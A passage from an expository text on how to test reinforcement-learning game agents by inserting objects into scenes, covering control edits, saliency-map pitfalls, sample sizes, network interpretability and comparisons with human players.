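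Survival depends on the agent's reward, so it is a less safe measure than it seems. The Crafter agent ended 69.0% of its games by walking into lava. It lost a tenth of a point for each unit of health lost to hunger or fighting, but nothing for dying in lava, so late in the game the lava could be the better choice. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a two-point penalty for dying, the behaviour disappeared. A tester who put lava beside the first agent and measured how long it lived could easily mistake its choice for a failure to recognise the danger.

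One way to get a clear result from a rollout is to make the agent choose between two actions. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of Pong with two balls. The extra ball was worth nothing to the first group of agents, but the second group earned a reward for hitting it with the paddle. The researchers gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both, and counted which one they went for. The first group mostly chose the ordinary ball and the second group mostly chose the extra one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences. The first group still went for the extra ball some of the time, which an average score would not have revealed.

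Rollouts vary a lot even when nothing has changed. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, and had every agent play 100 full games. They used no sticky actions. In Breakout, one set of ten agents averaged 209 points with a standard error of only 3.2, yet their scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q*bert, one set's scores formed two clusters, and the average of 2,425 fell between them, where hardly any games ended.

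An inserted enemy could easily split the scores into two groups, if the agent either escapes and plays on or dies at once. The average score would then be typical of neither group. Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores, which only requires running the trained agent more times.

### A bright patch on a heat map

An enemy that appears bright on a saliency map may suggest that the agent has noticed it and is reacting to it, but that claim still needs testing. In 2020, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested this kind of reasoning in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found 46 claims about game agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and these concerned the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, the inverted ships in Space Invaders and the deaths by suffocation in Seaquest.

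Atrey, Clary and Jensen argued that a claim based on a saliency map should name the objects that are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what it does as a result. A tester can then change the scene and see whether the claim holds. They tested three claims this way on agents trained with an algorithm called A2C, using Toybox to edit the game state.

The first was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, based on how often a gap in the bricks looks bright. The researchers slid the whole wall of bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but left it intact. If the agent had learned about tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about as bright. Instead, it became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right, so its brightness depended heavily on its position.

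The second concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as bright as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways and let the agent play 50 times with each:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
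- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Resetting or randomising the score clearly hurt the agent's play, while fixing it or counting down did much less harm. Yet the brightness of the score followed almost the same course in every case. The agent's behaviour changed and the map didn't. (The paper says that the correlation between the two was significant for only one edit, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. Either way, it was weak, at 0.27 or below.)

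The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies in Amidar, because enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the maps. In 1,000 frames of play, the maps made by painting out objects showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its brightness. Those made with Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method did, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But the correlations mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies nearer to the player or further away. In a normal game, many other things change along with an enemy's distance, and one of those could have produced the link.

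This last test reveals much less about the agent than about the map. The researchers measured how bright a moved enemy was on the map, not whether the agent avoided it, so the agent may have been good at avoiding nearby enemies.

To measure an agent's reaction to an enemy, the tester has to compare what the agent does when shown each of two pictures that the game could draw, one with the enemy and one without. Even an accurate blurring map wouldn't measure this reaction, because a bright patch on the map doesn't show which action would become more likely, and the patch comes from a blurred picture that the game could never draw.

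Maps are still useful for deciding what to edit. Beylier and colleagues added up the brightness on each object in Breakout, averaged it over 50 frames and followed it through training. They had ten agents for each of four algorithms. By the end, the bricks had about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN or a related algorithm, QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

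$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward over ten games. For the DQN and QR-DQN agents, $\Delta r$ was close to −1, so they lost nearly all their reward. For the A2C and PPO agents, it stayed near 0. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so the DQN and QR-DQN agents weren't fragile to every visual change.

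The maps predicted the result correctly, but this was only one edit in one game. DQN and QR-DQN are also closely related, so the contrast is closer to a comparison of two kinds of algorithm than of four. The recoloured bricks were needed to show that brightness in the maps was related to how the agents played.

### How many scenes and how many agents

Whichever measure the tester chooses, they should record it for each saved state with and without the object, then take the difference. Some states are much better for the player than others, and comparing results within the same state keeps that variation from obscuring the object's effect.

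The states also need to be independent. Two neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so 1,000 frames from one game contain far less information than 1,000 frames from different games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reports a correlation of −0.275, with a p-value of about $8 \times 10^{-19}$, from a single game of Amidar. That calculation treats every frame as independent, so the true evidence must be much weaker. Naderi and colleagues avoided this problem by using at most one state per game in each of the ordering tests above.

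Their 95% interval for the diamond ordering runs from 94.92% to 96.27%. For water and food, they describe getting such intervals by drawing a new sample of games from their own data 10,000 times, calculating the success rate each time, and taking the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Because all the tests used a single trained agent, an interval like this shows how much the figure might move if that agent played different games, but not what would happen with a different agent.

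Testing one agent is enough if the question is about that agent, for example because someone plans to use it. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about agents trained in a certain way, so variation between agents matters. This variation can be large. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, agents that differed only in their random seed went for different objects. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats such variation as a property of the training method. A method has high interventional robustness if its agents act alike when someone changes the scene, despite incidental differences in training such as the order of the data.

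A simple formula shows why more frames can't make up for too few agents. Suppose the tester measures how far an inserted enemy lowers the probability of going left. Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the average reaction from agent to agent, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation from scene to scene for one agent. With $m$ agents and $n$ separately drawn scenes for each, the standard error of the overall average is:

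$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{mn}}$$

If $\sigma_a = 0.3$ and $\sigma_s = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.30 with one agent and 10,000 scenes. With ten agents and 50 scenes each, it is about 0.10, using a twentieth as many scenes in total. Adding scenes shrinks only the second term. With a single agent, the tester can't estimate $\sigma_a$, and so can't tell from the data how misleading the result might be.

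Testing ten agents still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If all ten turn away from the enemy, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such agents that would do so is 69% to 100%. If the tester has only one agent and it turns away, the interval is 2.5% to 100%.

Testers have often stopped at one or two agents because training takes so much longer than testing. This is a weaker excuse now that JAXtari has made training much faster. A tester with ten agents should not test only the highest scorer. Clary and colleagues warn that the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, and that choosing by the maximum favours agents whose scores vary most. Likewise, if a tester tries an enemy in 40 places and reports the one with the biggest reaction, some of that reaction is probably chance, and the tester should measure it again in new states before relying on it.

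## Checking that the agent reacts to the object and not to the edit

Pasting an enemy into the corridor has side effects. The sprite may have edges or shades that the game never draws, and it may hide a pellet. It also makes the picture brighter and the scene less like the ones in training. Any of these could make the agent turn away. To rule them out, the tester repeats the test in the same scenes with control edits, which keep some of the side effects but leave out the enemy.

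| Control edit | What a reaction to it suggests |
|---|---|
| A real enemy cut out and pasted back in the same place | The editing code changes the picture |
| A patch in the background colour, with the sprite's outline | The agent is reacting to what the sprite hides |
| A plain rectangle with the sprite's area and average grey | The agent is reacting to brightness, or to any blob |
| The sprite with its pixels scrambled | The agent doesn't need the enemy's shape |
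| A harmless familiar object in the same place | The agent is reacting to any object there |

The tester can also place the enemy in many different positions. An agent that avoids enemies should react strongly when one blocks its route and weakly when one is behind a wall. If it reacts equally everywhere, the edit itself, not the enemy, is probably disrupting its play.

### Making the controls work

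Pasting an enemy back where it was is a sham edit. With hard-edged Atari sprites, the edited observation should be identical to the original, which the tester can check by subtracting one from the other. Any difference means the mask, the path or the timing is wrong.

Sham edits matter more when a generative model does the editing, because the model may redraw the whole picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers had an image editor remove one object and measured how far the models' answers shifted. As a control, they told the same editor to leave the picture as it was. Removing an object shifted the answers more than the control did, so the editor's unintended changes don't explain the whole effect.

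They also threw out edits that changed more than 20% of the pixels or had fewer than half of the changed pixels inside the object's outline. These checks and one other left only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a similar check. A game tester can be much stricter and require every changed screen pixel to lie inside the sprite's outline.

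Overall brightness is the easiest side effect to dismiss because it barely changes. On a black background, a sprite with a grey level of 200 that covers 17 pixels once the picture is shrunk to 84 by 84 raises the picture's average by about half a grey level out of 255. The agent could still react to the brightness at that one spot, so the controls include a plain rectangle.

Blank patches can themselves change a network's answer, though. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and recorded when a standard convolutional network's answer changed. The answer soon changed, even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the answers were largely unrelated to the photograph. With half of it black, the network too often answered "maze" or "crossword puzzle", apparently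 because of the pattern of squares.

Training a convolutional network on pictures with missing squares made it react less to the squares themselves, but a game tester can't retrain an agent without creating a different one. A sprite-sized patch covers only about 0.2% of an Atari frame, so its effect should be much smaller. But most game agents also use convolutional networks, so they may still react to a blank patch itself and not to what it hides.

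Scrambling a sprite this small is easy to get wrong. If the sprite has only one colour, shuffling the pixels inside its outline changes nothing. Shuffling single pixels over the whole rectangle, including the gaps, produces a dim blob once the picture shrinks. For example, if 50 of 80 pixels have a grey value of 200 and the rest are black, much of the blob will be close to 125. Shuffling blocks of two or three pixels a side keeps more of the contrast. The tester should try several shuffles, in case one looks like an enemy, and keep each one the same across the stacked frames so that it doesn't flicker.

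### Objects pasted into photographs

The best-known evidence that pasting has side effects comes from object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of one photograph and pasted them into another. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, a detector missed it at several positions and called it a chair at another. The detector also sometimes missed or relabeled other objects that the elephant didn't overlap.

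To find out how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved the pasted object across each of 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. At every position, they compared the boxes around the original objects with the boxes from the unedited photograph. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below a threshold, with missing boxes lowering the average.

| Positions included | Overlap below 0.5 | Overlap below 0.95 | Overlap below 0.99 |
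|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

The 0.99 threshold counts boxes that barely moved, so the first column is a better guide to serious errors. Most of these errors disappear when the pasted object covers nothing, which suggests that covering was the main cause, though it can't explain the remaining 4.5%. A game tester should therefore check what lies under the sprite before looking for subtler causes.

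Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the detectors mix signals from an object with signals from its surroundings. In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't correct the label, but when they also blacked out the pixels around the cat inside the box, the label changed to "cat". When they then added random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". Copying an object to another part of the same photograph also caused errors, so unusual combinations of objects can't be the whole explanation.

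They also suggest that the abrupt edges of pasted objects might be the cause, but they didn't test blended edges or blank patches. Other evidence on edges is mixed. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that detectors trained on crudely pasted objects performed poorly, and that blending the edges helped. *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019) found that blurring the edges didn't help. Both studies used pasted pictures for training, so they are weak evidence of how an already trained network reacts to one. Real sprites in Atari games have hard edges, so blurring a pasted one could make it look less natural.

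More recent models can also be confused by an object that doesn't belong in a scene. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) replaced objects in photographs with others that fitted the scene to varying degrees, for example by putting an out-of-place object on an office desk. The surroundings helped vision-language models identify objects that fitted but distracted them from those that didn't. The Frostbite agents that undervalued an igloo on a dark background may have had a similar problem.

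### A bystander that stops a robot

An unfamiliar scene can disrupt an agent even when there are no pixels to edit. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walked on the other side of a road that neither human nor robot could cross. The robots received a short list of exact positions and other numbers, so hard edges, covered objects and brightness couldn't affect them.

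The human had no effect on the task and moved at random during training. The robots scored close to the maximum of 6. Lim and Soh then trained three adversaries against each robot. Each adversary controlled the human and earned reward when the robot did badly. Over 30 runs per pairing, the most damaging adversaries cut a robot's average return by up to 126%. The drop can exceed 100% because the robot loses a little reward at every step. Typically, the human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving.

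The likely cause is that the human had rarely been there in training. Its random steps had kept it near its starting point, so Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human that walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning. These robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 against every adversary, though Lim and Soh don't make clear whether the adversaries had been retrained against them.

This experiment shows how badly an irrelevant object can disrupt an agent, but not how often this would happen. The adversaries had 800,000 training steps to find the most damaging behaviour, while a tester places an object without knowing its effect. The result is still a good reason to include a harmless object among the controls.

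### Changing textures in a shooting game

In *Assessing the Robustness of Deep Q-Network Agents*, Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues (2021) changed the look of ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent moves sideways in a room and has to shoot one motionless monster. The researchers tested four DQN agents, each trained with a different set of textures, in 24 combinations of monster, floor, walls and ceiling, with 200 episodes per test. A score of about 70 or more means the agent reliably kills the monster, while an agent that does nothing scores about −240.

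The agent trained on the standard textures scored 77 with those textures and 73 when flat colours replaced everything, including the monster. But when an animated pattern replaced only the floor, its score fell to −152. Although the monster looked the same as in training, the agent kept firing regardless of where the monster was.

Changing the whole room did far less harm than changing the floor, which doesn't fit well with Serafim and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls as more pixels change. Their other suggestion, that the agent couldn't tell the animated patterns from the monster, is a better explanation. A pasted sprite could cause the same confusion, and testing a scrambled version of the sprite would help reveal it.

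Another agent trained with a dark blue rectangle as the monster. It scored at least 75 whenever the rectangle was present, whatever the room looked like, but did nothing when it met the standard monster. When shown a half-and-half blend of the two monsters, it scored 75 if the blend had a clear blue border and 28 if it didn't. The paper says the agent didn't act without the border, but doing nothing would score about −240. Killing the monster in about 85% of episodes and doing nothing in the rest would give a score of 28. The agent saw only greys, so it must have been using the monster's darkness or outline, not its blue colour.

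There was only one agent for each set of textures, so some of these differences may come from the random seed. But Blüml and colleagues found something similar in Breakout. Turning all the bricks red hardly affected the agents. The DQN agent's score went from 123 to 144, and the PPO agent's went from 391 to 413. Turning just the paddle and ball red, which changes far fewer pixels, cut both scores to 4. The agents seem to be affected much more by which pixels change than by how many.

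The brick result conflicts with the study by Beylier and colleagues, whose DQN agents lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The two studies trained their agents separately, and the new colours may have differed in brightness. Anyone recolouring an object should therefore report its greyscale values before and after the change.

Position can matter just as much. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO's rose slightly from 1,406 to 1,533. The DQN scores varied widely between episodes, but drawing a sprite one pixel away from where the game would draw it may still affect how an agent plays.

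### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenes in which the agent approaches the corridor. The enemy has light and dark parts. All the numbers below are invented.

| What the tester inserts | Scenes in which the agent turns away (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Enemy | 80% |
| Enemy with its pixels scrambled | 70% |
| Plain rectangle with the same area and average grey | 15% |

Inserting the enemy makes the agent turn away in 70 more scenes than it does without an insertion, compared with 60 more for the scrambled enemy and only 5 more for the rectangle. Covering something up and raising the average brightness therefore explain very little of this reaction. The agent can't be relying only on the enemy's shape, because scrambling destroys the shape but leaves most of the reaction. The simplest remaining explanation is that the agent avoids these light and dark pixels in almost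 any arrangement.

The remaining gap of 10 scenes might reflect some sensitivity to shape, or it might be chance. To judge this, the tester has to compare the two versions scene by scene. If the agent avoided only the intact enemy in 14 scenes and only the scrambled one in 4, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If those counts were 20 and 10, the percentages would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.10.

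The agent may turn away from the intact enemy because it recognises that enemy, and from the scrambled one because it looks strange, so a high score for the scrambled enemy doesn't prove that both reactions have the same cause. To find out whether they do, the tester can insert a familiar fruit, both intact and scrambled, with different shades but similar contrast.

| Explanation | Intact fruit | Scrambled fruit |
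|---|---|---|
| Avoids any detailed object in the corridor | Turns away | Turns away |
| Avoids the enemy's shades in any arrangement | Goes left | Goes left |
| Recognises the enemy, and also avoids strange patterns | Goes left | Turns away |

If the agent turns away only from the scrambled fruit, scrambling was a bad control, and the agent may recognise enemies after all.

The tester should run the controls for every measure, because one measure can pass them while another fails. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a vision-language model by adding an internal signal for an object that wasn't in a photograph, then asking whether the object was there. The share of "yes" answers rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, but a signal for an unrelated object, or a random one, had a similar effect. When the model was asked for a caption instead, up to 87% of captions mentioned the object with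 the correct signal, and none did with either control signal. The yes-or-no answers alone would have given no evidence that the model was responding to that particular object.

### Choosing the next control

In all but the last row of the table below, the agent turns away from the inserted enemy. The table lists only the most likely causes.

| Pattern of results | Most likely cause | Next control |
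|---|---|---|
| Pasting a real enemy back changes the observation | A fault in the editing code | Fix the code and repeat every test |
| Agent also avoids a patch in the background colour | The sprite hides something important | Move the sprite so that it covers nothing |
| Agent avoids the plain rectangle but not the background-coloured patch | Brightness at that spot | Darken the enemy without changing its shape |
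| Agent avoids the scrambled enemy but not the rectangle | The enemy's shades, or the strangeness of the scrambled sprite | Insert intact and scrambled fruit |
| Agent avoids the intact fruit too | Any object in that place | Put the fruit where fruit normally appears |
| Agent reacts equally wherever the enemy is | A general response to an unfamiliar picture | Sweep the fruit over the same positions |
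| Reaction comes and goes when the sprite moves by one pixel | Alignment with the grid of the small picture | Compare with an enemy drawn by the game |
| Agent avoids only the intact enemy, and mainly when it blocks the route | The enemy's appearance | Try new scenes and separately trained agents |
| Agent doesn't react to the enemy at all | The sprite is lost in preprocessing, or the agent doesn't recognise it there | Check the final observation, then try the enemy's usual background |

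## What a reaction shows about understanding

Suppose the agent has passed every control. It turns away from the enemy, mainly when the enemy blocks its route, and it walks past the fruit and the scrambled sprite. Different people might conclude that the agent sees the enemy, knows what enemies are, expects this one to attack, or understands the game. The result can be good evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another.

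### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent detects the object | Its output, or a signal inside its network, changes with the object but not with the control edits |
| The agent treats the object as one of a kind | It reacts alike to members of the kind in new places and scenes, and differently to lookalikes |
| The agent predicts what the object will do | Its reaction depends on where the object is going, not just on where it is |
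| The agent understands the game | It combines several rules correctly in new situations, including ones where its usual response would be wrong |

Most of the tests so far check whether the agent detects an object and tells its kind. To test prediction, the tester can build two observations with the same newest frame. In one, the older frames show the enemy approaching, and in the other they show it leaving. Since the newest frame is the same, a different reaction must come from the enemy's motion. Even then, the agent might only be avoiding anything that gets closer. The tester can make this harder by putting a wall across the enemy's path, or by giving the player just enough time to pass the junction before the enemy arrives. An agent that predicts the enemy's movement should keep going in both cases.

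There is no agreed test for understanding a game, so it's more useful to name the game's rules and test an agent on combinations of them. For example, the Frostbite agents with object masks valued fish and crabs differently but barely distinguished an escape route from a dead end. This is some evidence that they sorted objects into kinds, but no evidence that they understood the game.

An agent can also predict well while following the wrong object, as the Pong agents did with the opponent's paddle.

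### Results with more than one cause

If the agent walks straight into the enemy, it may not have detected the enemy, may have had no reason to avoid it, or may have memorised a response to the junction that overrides what it detects. If the agent avoids the same sprite where enemies normally appear, it can detect the sprite and has reason to avoid it, so the problem is specific to the corridor.

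An appropriate reaction is also ambiguous, because the agent may be responding only to colour or brightness. For example, one ViZDoom agent reliably killed a dark rectangle but did nothing when it met the standard monster.

### How much a control is worth

Bayes' rule, used to compare the two agents in the square room, can also measure how informative a control is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Let $K$ be the explanation that the agent treats enemies as a kind, and $B$ the explanation that it avoids anything bright on the left. The probabilities below are invented.

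| Result | Probability under K | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns away from the enemy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Agent goes left past a fruit of the same brightness | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.13 | 6.4 |

If the two explanations start out equally likely, seeing the agent avoid the enemy raises the probability of $K$ from 50% to only 51%. Adding the fruit raises it to 86%. (Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two results are independent once we know which explanation is true.)

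Repeating the enemy test is a poor substitute for the control. A single fruit test gives a ratio of 6, while twenty repeats of the enemy test in which the agent always turned away would give at most about 3. The ratio from repeats would be lower in practice because the same agent tends to do the same thing in similar scenes.

The calculation covers only the explanations the tester thought of. An agent that avoids the enemy's shades however they are arranged would produce the same two results, so the 86% is too high unless a test with the scrambled enemy has ruled that explanation out.

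Some explanations predict the same behaviour under every control. For example, an agent will keep walking if it doesn't detect the enemy, or if it detects the enemy but the detection doesn't affect its actions. The tester has to look inside the network to distinguish between these explanations.

### Signals inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner instead. Anyone watching the mouse pass the cheese might assume the network had not detected it.

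In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of signals that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By viewing the channels with the cheese in different places, they found 11 that tracked its location.

They then checked whether the mouse's route depended on those channels. In 200 mazes, they replaced the channels' signals with signals from another maze and recorded the most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% measures how much the swap itself disturbs the network, as a sham edit would.

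Raising just one of the 32,768 signals at that stage often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably has other signals for cheese that the researchers didn't find.

This is strong evidence that the network detects cheese and that the signal affects what the mouse does. Using three distances in each maze, Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the mouse more, even after allowing for the length of the path. This preference is odd in a maze and would be hard to discover from one or two inserted pieces of cheese.

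Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later removed the cheese. In their example, the mouse still moved up, towards the corner, with a probability of over 80%. They also looked for a channel specific to cheese in early layers and found none. They used only a handful of mazes, but the contrast with the channels halfway through the network illustrates why failing to find a signal in one layer doesn't mean that the network lacks it.

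### Object detectors and varied training

Researchers also looked for object signals in a CoinRun network and found signals for coins, enemies and buzzsaws in its third layer. They edited the weights to weaken the response to buzzsaws, which the player has to jump over, and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. When they left the weights alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent died from buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels. The signal therefore accounted for only part of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws.

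The signals could also be wrong. At one point the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network responded to the crouching player as if it were a buzzsaw. An inserted object could cause the same kind of error, and the tester would see the agent react to something that isn't there.

These clear signals seem to depend on varied training. The researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two of the researchers then rated how consistently each network's features picked out sensible objects. On average, they found 20% of the features interpretable with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels completed only about 63% of new levels, while those trained on 100,000 completed about 99%. In one network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly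 through the level, as if the network had memorised how long the level would take.

The ratings were subjective, the raters disagreed a lot about the same networks, and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. But the result supports the idea that an agent trained on one fixed game has less need for a general enemy signal, so a tester has less reason to assume that it has one.

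Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the agent uses it. In an agent that plays Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter, simple classifiers could identify likely goals from the network's activity. Classifiers that used only the raw observation did just as well, so the activity added no information about goals beyond what was already in the input. Editing the activity along the directions the classifiers had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

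Evidence for prediction would have to come from signals about things that haven't happened yet. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) attempts to provide it by describing the mechanism of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. If a tester can find the signals for a planned route, they can insert an obstacle on that route and see whether the plan changes before the player moves.

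### Is it fair to test an agent outside its training?

One could object that inserting objects tests the agent in unfamiliar scenes. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its play in the scenes it meets. Many sets of weights would play those scenes equally well, and nothing in training favours the ones that also work elsewhere. The agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar scene may therefore depend on accidents such as the random seed. On this view, failing to avoid an enemy in the corridor is weak evidence of how well the agent handles enemies where they usually are.

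Witty and colleagues accept part of this, since they would not expect any agent to cope with a screen of random pixels. But they argue that their edits to Amidar were small, plausible and not chosen to make the agent fail, and that a capable agent should handle them. They compare a failing agent to a self-driving car that has trained on ordinary roads and then drives erratically on a newly paved one. Most people would say that the car hadn't learned to drive well enough. As evidence that the demand can be met, they point to earlier work in which agents with a more suitable representation of objects coped with similar changes.

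The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small change. Filling in one stretch of track looks trivial to a person, but it pushed the activity in the Amidar network's last layer far from its activity during training. A defender of the agent can say that the scene was therefore far outside its training. Witty and colleagues can reply that this is the fault they were looking for, because a network with a useful representation of track would have represented the original and altered scenes similarly.

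Which side is right depends on the claim about the agent. If the claim is only that the agent scores well in ordinary Amidar, its failure in an edited game is irrelevant. If the claim is that the agent has learned what enemies are, that includes enemies in new places, so a failure there counts against the claim. Researchers have made the stronger kind of claim. Blüml and colleagues quote a 2015 paper by Mnih's group that describes the agent's task as using what it has learned to generalise to new situations.

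There is also evidence that agents' behaviour outside training isn't arbitrary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them on a second goal. They then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that the agent had never seen, with one new colour and two new shapes in the set.

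To test whether an agent's choices were consistent, the researchers gave each object a score and assumed that the agent would usually choose the one with the higher score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage of training, the agents were often still attracted to features of the first goal, even when those features no longer earned any reward.

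Training clearly influences these choices without determining them, so a tester can learn something from them. But consistent preferences don't show that an agent understands, because an agent that is simply drawn to crosses would have very consistent preferences too. Shape mattered more than colour for these agents, while most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested chose a yellow gem over a red line, so a tester can't assume that agents in general rely on shape or that they rely on colour.

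### Comparing agents with people

Blüml and colleagues concluded from their simplified Atari games that agents "are not even close to Human Intelligence", as their title puts it. They explain in a footnote that by intelligence they mean the ability to adapt to simplified versions of tasks that involve relations between objects, which people "handle with ease" and agents fail at. The experiment supports the title almost automatically under that definition, but the title suggests much more to anyone who hasn't read the footnote.

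The case for a real gap is still strong. The agents had trained for the equivalent of more than 900 hours of play per game, while the people had practised for minutes. An agent that had learned to cross the road by watching the cars probably wouldn't have struggled so much when the cars were parked.

The comparison favors people in several ways. They bring a lifetime of relevant knowledge. They know that a car that isn't moving can't run anyone over, and that a kangaroo with no monkeys around can go straight to its joey. The agents started with random weights and saw only one game. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game and try something else when a strategy failed, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. And Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 games for the human study partly because most agents did worse on them and they expected people to do well. The results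 show that large gaps exist, but they overstate the gap on a typical change.

Psychologists distinguish between competence, what someone knows or can do, and performance, what they manage in a particular test. A person who knows a route may still get lost in fog. An agent could likewise have useful knowledge of enemies and fail because the altered picture disrupts something else. This possibility makes low scores hard to interpret, but if an agent never shows the knowledge in any fair test, there is no reason to believe it has it.

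Prior knowledge may explain why people adapt better than the agents, but it doesn't remove the difference. Blüml and colleagues recommend building more human-like assumptions into agents, such as a division of the screen into objects, although their own object-based agents still struggled with many changes. The two sides could therefore agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about whether the failures reveal a flaw in how the agents learn or a lack of the experience that people start with.

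Some changes to the experiment would help separate the two. Researchers could let the agents keep learning for the same 15 minutes (about 54,000 frames), or count only the first minute of human play. They could show people the same small grey pictures the agents receive. They could also redraw the cars and monkeys as meaningless shapes for both groups, from the start of training, so people couldn't rely on what they know about the real things. If people still adapted much better with these changes, prior knowledge of familiar objects would be a poor explanation.

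### Does the Crafter critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues argue that their Crafter agent's critic has formed an implicit world model, meaning it has learned how the environment works and can use this to predict the future. Their main evidence is that its value estimates are usually in the expected order.

A much simpler mechanism could pass the same tests. Consider this formula, with invented numbers:

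$$V = 5 - 0.1\,n + [D \wedge P_i] + [I \wedge P_s] + 0.6\,[R] + 0.5\,[W]\,\frac{(9-h)(9-d)}{81}$$

A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. $D$ means that a diamond is in view, $I$ iron, $R$ a ripe plant and $W$ water. $P_i$ means that the agent has an iron pickaxe, $P_s$ means that it has a stone one, and $\wedge$ means "and". The inventory holds $n$ items, and $h$ and $d$ are the agent's health and drink levels, each out of 9.

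The formula gives a diamond with an iron pickaxe the highest value of the four versions, because the bonus of 1 outweighs the 0.1 lost for carrying the pickaxe. The same is true of iron with a stone pickaxe. The formula gives ripe plants a higher value than unripe ones, and it assigns value to water only when health and drink are both below their maximum. A similar term would cover cows. Like the critic, the formula usually gives a fuller inventory a lower value.

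The formula even reproduces one of the critic's failures. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but Naderi and colleagues report that the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has that pickaxe than when it doesn't. They attribute this to the critic's lower values for fuller inventories. The formula has no bonus for stone, so having the pickaxe only lowers the value by 0.1.

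This formula is a short list of cues with a weight for each, and no part of it predicts what will happen next. A network could learn such a list because these combinations of cues tend to come before reward. The orderings are therefore consistent with either a world model or a few learned combinations of cues.

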